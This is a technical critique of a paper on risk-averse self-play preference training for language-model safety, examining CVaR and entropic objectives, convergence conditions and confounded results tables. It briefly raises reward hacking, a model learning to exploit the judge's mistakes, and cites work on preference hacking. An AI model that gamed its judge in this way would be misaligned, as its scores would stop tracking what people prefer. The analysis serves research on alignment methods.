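| Strong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Typical | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

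CVaR widens the gap between strong and typical responses from 0.16 to 0.20, but narrows the gap between typical and weak ones from 0.36 to 0.25. With λ = 0.1 and the original model as the reference, the best policy against this opponent gives a strong response 71% of the time under the mean and 78% under CVaR, but its rate of weak responses also rises, from 0.4% to 0.9%. Training that is risk-averse about opponents can therefore make the model's own worst responses more common.

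With only two kinds of response, accounting for opponent risk would not change the gap between them. The better response's win probability exceeds the worse one's by the same amount whichever kind the opponent gives, so any risk measure that shifts by a constant when that constant is added to every outcome gives the same gap as the mean.

The combination of risk aversion and imperfect optimisation comes from work on games in general. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, used it to find equilibria that are feasible to compute. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the resulting equilibrium in games with many steps, where it is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs.

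### Why self-play still works

With risk aversion, the two players' payoffs no longer always add up to 1. If one player's win probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so is the other's. Each player's CVaR at the 50% level is then 0.1, and the two add up to 0.2. Losing that property could have meant training two separate models, which would take a lot of compute.

Horwitz and colleagues show that one model is still enough. Adding a constant to an outcome adds the same constant to its CVaR or entropic risk. If X is a response's win probability, then

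R(1 − X) = 1 + R(−X)

The first player's score for a response is therefore always 1 more than the second player's for the same response. A constant added to every score cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so both players still face the same problem and can share a policy. This argument requires both players to use the same risk measure. Other cautious objectives can lose the symmetry. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) lowers preference estimates to allow for gaps in the data, and notes that this breaks the symmetry that efficient algorithms rely on.

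Sharing a policy does not guarantee that training settles down. The convergence proof needs a drift penalty strong enough to outweigh the distortion from risk aversion. For CVaR at level a, Horwitz and colleagues give the sufficient condition

a ≥ Δ² / (Δ² + λ/2)

where Δ is the largest difference between a response's win probabilities against its easiest and hardest opponents. With free text, Δ should be close to 1, since almost any response beats gibberish and loses to an excellent answer. At a = 0.25, the condition then requires λ to be at least 6. With win rates between 0 and 1, such a strong penalty would let training change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/6), or about 1.18.

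The trained models changed far more than that, so this guarantee almost certainly doesn't cover them. Training may still converge when the condition fails, and it did look stable. Gradient sizes stayed within a normal range, and accuracy on training pairs levelled off after about 2,000 of the 4,680 steps.

The guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset is even weaker in practice. Its error bound for entropic risk contains the factor e^(4β), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 10, the value used for the best model.

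### Estimating the risk from eight samples

For each prompt, the program samples K = 8 responses from the current model to serve as opponents. It computes a response's win probability against each and combines the eight numbers into an estimate ŵ(y). For CVaR at the 25% level, this is the average of the lowest two. For two responses y and y′, training then minimises

(log[π(y) π₀(y′) / (π(y′) π₀(y))] − (ŵ(y) − ŵ(y′))/λ)²

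The loss is zero for every pair exactly when the policy has the equilibrium form above, with ŵ in place of w. With only one opponent sample, every risk measure equals that sample's win probability, so training can't be risk-averse in this way.

A CVaR estimate from eight samples is rough and usually optimistic. If win probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at the 25% level would be 0.125, but the lowest two of eight samples would average 0.167. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games* that CVaR gradients from finite samples are generally biased, though they prove a limit on the accumulated error. Horwitz and colleagues avoid this bias in theory by learning the tail's cutoff as a separate variable, but acknowledge that some remains if the cutoff is estimated from the same samples. The loss depends only on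 the difference between two scores, so any bias the scores share cancels out.

For entropic risk, they keep a running estimate of the bias and subtract it from the gradient. In a small artificial game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the squared error remaining after training from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 130 samples, the correction made almost no difference. The language-model experiments don't compare training with and without the correction, so it is unclear how much it helps there.

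### The experiment

Horwitz and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on ordinary instructions to produce the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model, which was the starting point for all the other models in the study. They then trained those models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of response pairs labeled for helpfulness and harm, by adjusting a smaller set of added weights instead of changing the whole network. A judge model chose between responses during training.

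In the tests, each model gave four responses to each prompt and faced eight opponents, which were separate from the eight opponent samples in training. Five of the opponents were the SFT model at temperatures from 0.1 to 3, and the other three were two Qwen models and SmolLM2. Some opponents were very easy to beat, because the SFT model produces near-gibberish at a temperature of 3.

The test prompts came in four groups:

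- 100 random prompts
- 100 "conflict" prompts, where the more helpful response is not the safer one
- 100 prompts with the most severe safety violations
- 136 prompts with the mildest violations

A response earned a combined win only if the judge preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer. Two identical models would therefore each earn a combined win at most half the time, and usually less. The same judge provided the preferences in training and testing, so the preference results can't show whether a model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* raises this possibility for a model that was trained to beat one fixed opponent and did worse than expected under a different preference model.

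Horwitz and colleagues measured consistency with within-prompt variance, which is the variance of win rates across a model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and opponents. They measured tail robustness with prompt-level CVaR, for which they averaged each prompt's combined win rate over responses and opponents, then took the CVaR over prompts at levels of 0.25 and 0.125. Their robustness ratio is the CVaR at level 0.25 divided by the mean.

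The methods being compared differed in more than their risk measure. All the risk-trained models used a sampler that put at least four examples from each severity group into every batch, and the paper lists this sampler among the differences between methods. Some of their advantage on harmful prompts could therefore come from seeing such prompts more regularly. The sampler also makes the test groups less unfamiliar than Horwitz and colleagues suggest, because the severity levels had appeared in training even though the prompts were new.

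### Results on the worst prompts

The next table gives the average combined win rate (%) on the worst 12.5% of prompts and the robustness ratio averaged over the four groups. "Mirror descent" is simple self-play with one step per update, and "extragradient" adds the trial step.

| Model | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 18.3% |
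| EGPO, downloaded | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 28.5% |
| Nash-MD, neutral | 22.9 | 28.0 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 59.5% |
| Extragradient, neutral | 27.9 | 32.4 | 54.9 | 41.2 | 62.5% |
| Mirror descent, neutral | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 65.6% |
| Extragradient, entropic β = 5 | 36.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 66.1% |
| Mirror descent, entropic β = 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 66.2% |
| Mirror descent, entropic β = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 69.7% |
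| Mirror descent, CVaR 0.25 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 67.6% |
| Mirror descent, CVaR 0.125 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 66.1% |

The entropic model with β = 10 did best in every group. On random prompts, it scored 37.1 ± 9.5, compared with 27.1 ± 12.3 for neutral mirror descent. These ranges overlap heavily, as expected with so few prompts in the tail. The paper mentions both standard deviations across runs and 95% bootstrap intervals, but the ± figures in the table aren't labeled as either. If they are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the difference is 10 ± 15.5 points. But both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might give a narrower range.

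The other risk-trained models did not consistently beat neutral mirror descent. The table below gives the change in CVaR at the 25% level, in percentage points.

| Risk-trained model | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, entropic β = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Mirror descent, entropic β = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Extragradient, entropic β = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
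| Mirror descent, CVaR 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Mirror descent, CVaR 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Average | +4.7 | +2.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

Seven of the 20 changes were negative, and only one model improved in all four groups. Averaged over the five models, the gain was clearest on random prompts and close to zero on the two groups of unsafe prompts. Focusing on the best of the five models also exaggerates the benefit, because its result is probably partly due to luck.

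The extragradient model looks better against its own risk-neutral version, which it beat on the worst 12.5% of prompts in all four groups, by 1.7 to 8.9 points. This is useful evidence that risk aversion helps, as long as the two models differ in nothing else that matters.

For Horwitz and colleagues' best model, the advantage of risk training widened deeper in the tail in only one of the four prompt groups, although they say it widens in all four. On random prompts, it grew from 6.6 points at the 25% level to 10.0 at 12.5%. It stayed at about 6.4 points on conflict prompts and 3.7 on the most severe ones, and it shrank slightly on the mildest.

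Training on a deeper CVaR did not improve the deeper test tail either. The model trained at level 0.125 scored 30.8 on the worst 12.5% of random prompts, while the one trained at 0.25 scored 36.8. There is no strong reason to expect the training and test levels to match, since the training level refers to opponents' responses and the test level to prompts. At level 0.125, the training signal also depends on only one of the eight opponent samples, which makes it noisier.

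Horwitz and colleagues also report high robustness ratios for risk-trained models across individual types of harm. But they divide the 100 most severe prompts into 17 categories. If each prompt belonged to only one category, the average category would have about six prompts, and its worst quarter would be one or two.

### Eight samples or one

The tables label the neutral models "k = 1", but the figures label them "K = 8". If k = 1 means one opponent sample, the tables compare risk-averse training on eight samples with neutral training on one. The gains could then come from the extra samples rather than from risk aversion, because averaging over eight opponents gives a much less noisy estimate of the win rate.

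The results on random prompts fit this reading. The tables show the largest gains on these prompts, but according to the paper's description of the win-rate curves, neutral and risk-averse models with K = 8 are largely indistinguishable there. Both can be true if most of the gain came from using eight samples.

The results on unsafe prompts are harder to reconcile. In the figures, the neutral K = 8 model reportedly degrades sharply on both the most severe and the mildest violations. In the tables, neutral mirror descent ranks second to the β = 10 model on the mildest violations and ties for second on the most severe. Either the two labels refer to different models, and neutral training on one sample did better on unsafe prompts than neutral training on eight, or they refer to the same model, and the figures and tables disagree.

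The EGPO baseline in the tables is a downloaded model, and Horwitz and colleagues say that the neutral extragradient model is their own retrained version. On the worst 12.5% of random prompts, retraining raised the score from 4.8 to 27.9. That is more than twice the gain from adding risk aversion, and it must come from differences in training other than the risk measure. A large lead over the downloaded model is therefore weak evidence that either risk aversion or multiple samples help.

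### A better tail or a better average

A model that wins more often overall usually wins more often on its worst prompts too. Dividing CVaR by the mean is meant to correct for this, but the ratio also tends to rise with the mean, because a model that nearly always wins has little room for a bad tail. Against the easiest opponents, every model's ratio was close to 1.

An alternative is to compare failures. The tables omit the mean win rates, but assuming one for the neutral model makes it possible to calculate the others from the ratios and CVaR gains. If neutral mirror descent won 70% of the time on random and conflict prompts and 80% on the two groups of unsafe prompts, the entropic model with β = 10 would have the following results, counting every response that doesn't earn a combined win as a failure.

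| Prompt group | Failures on all prompts | Change | Failures on the worst 25% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.0% → 26.5% | −12% | 61.1% → 54.5% | −11% |
| Conflict | 30.0% → 26.0% | −13% | 58.8% → 52.4% | −11% |
| Most severe | 20.0% → 18.0% | −10% | 39.4% → 35.7% | −9% |
| Mildest | 20.0% → 18.2% | −9% | 42.4% → 39.3% | −7% |

With risk training, failures on the worst prompts fell by about the same proportion as failures overall, or by slightly less. Other starting means that fit the tables give much the same result. The improvement on the worst prompts would still matter to users, but by this measure it isn't evidence that opponent risk has a special effect on the prompt-level tail.

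The framework could target that tail directly by applying a risk measure over prompts instead of opponents, which would give more weight to the prompts where the model does worst. The closest methods in the experiments gave more weight to severe categories of harm or applied CVaR across those categories. On the two groups of unsafe prompts, these methods did better than the neutral K = 8 models but were less stable across groups than the models trained with opponent risk.

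### Does lower variance lead to a better tail?

Within-prompt variance was roughly 3 to 5 times lower for the risk-trained models than for SFT and EGPO. The neutral K = 8 models fell in between. The entropic model had the lowest variance in both preference and safety win rates, followed closely by the CVaR model. Horwitz and colleagues conclude that training on multiple samples generally reduces variance but that this alone "does not translate to tail robustness", whereas risk-averse training improves both.

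Part of the fall in variance probably reflects higher win rates, which lower the maximum possible variance. Raising the win rate from 50% to 90% lowers that maximum by a factor of 2.8, and raising it to 95% lowers it by a factor of 5.3. The trained models had very high preference win rates on severe prompts, so variance on those prompts could fall 3- to 5-fold without any separate effect on consistency.

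The order of the models also fits poorly with the claim about the tail. SFT and EGPO had the highest variance and by far the worst tails. Neutral K = 8 training improved both, and risk-averse training reportedly improved both further. Variance and tail performance therefore seem to have improved together, rather than one improving without the other. The claim rests on the gap between the neutral and risk-averse K = 8 models, but those models also differed in variance. If low variance did lead to a good tail, we would expect the same order.

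Models with similar variance but clearly different tails, or the reverse, would show that response consistency and tail robustness can vary independently. Nash-MD might have been an example. On the most severe prompts, its variance was close to that of SFT and EGPO, but in the table its score on the worst 12.5% of those prompts is 52.5, compared with 11.0 for EGPO. Nash-MD would then have inconsistent responses but a fairly good prompt-level tail. However, the paper's figures for the same prompts reportedly show Nash-MD's tail behaving like those of SFT and EGPO, so the figures and the table may again describe different models.

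Sampling only four responses per prompt also partly links the two measures, because noisy responses make the prompt-level tail look worse than it is. The effect is probably small here. Suppose that mean win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, that a neutral model's responses to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 15, and that both follow a bell curve. Sampling noise would then lower the measured CVaR at the 12.5% level by about 2.2 points for the neutral model, and by about 1.1 points for a risk-trained model with half the within-prompt variance. This difference would explain about one point of the ten-point gap on random prompts.

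Horwitz and colleagues may still be right that lower variance is not enough, since within-prompt variance doesn't limit how badly a model does on its worst prompts. But their experiment doesn't test this cleanly. A cleaner test would train neutral and risk-averse models with the same number of opponent samples and the same prompt sampler, then compare the tails of models with similar means and similar within-prompt variance.
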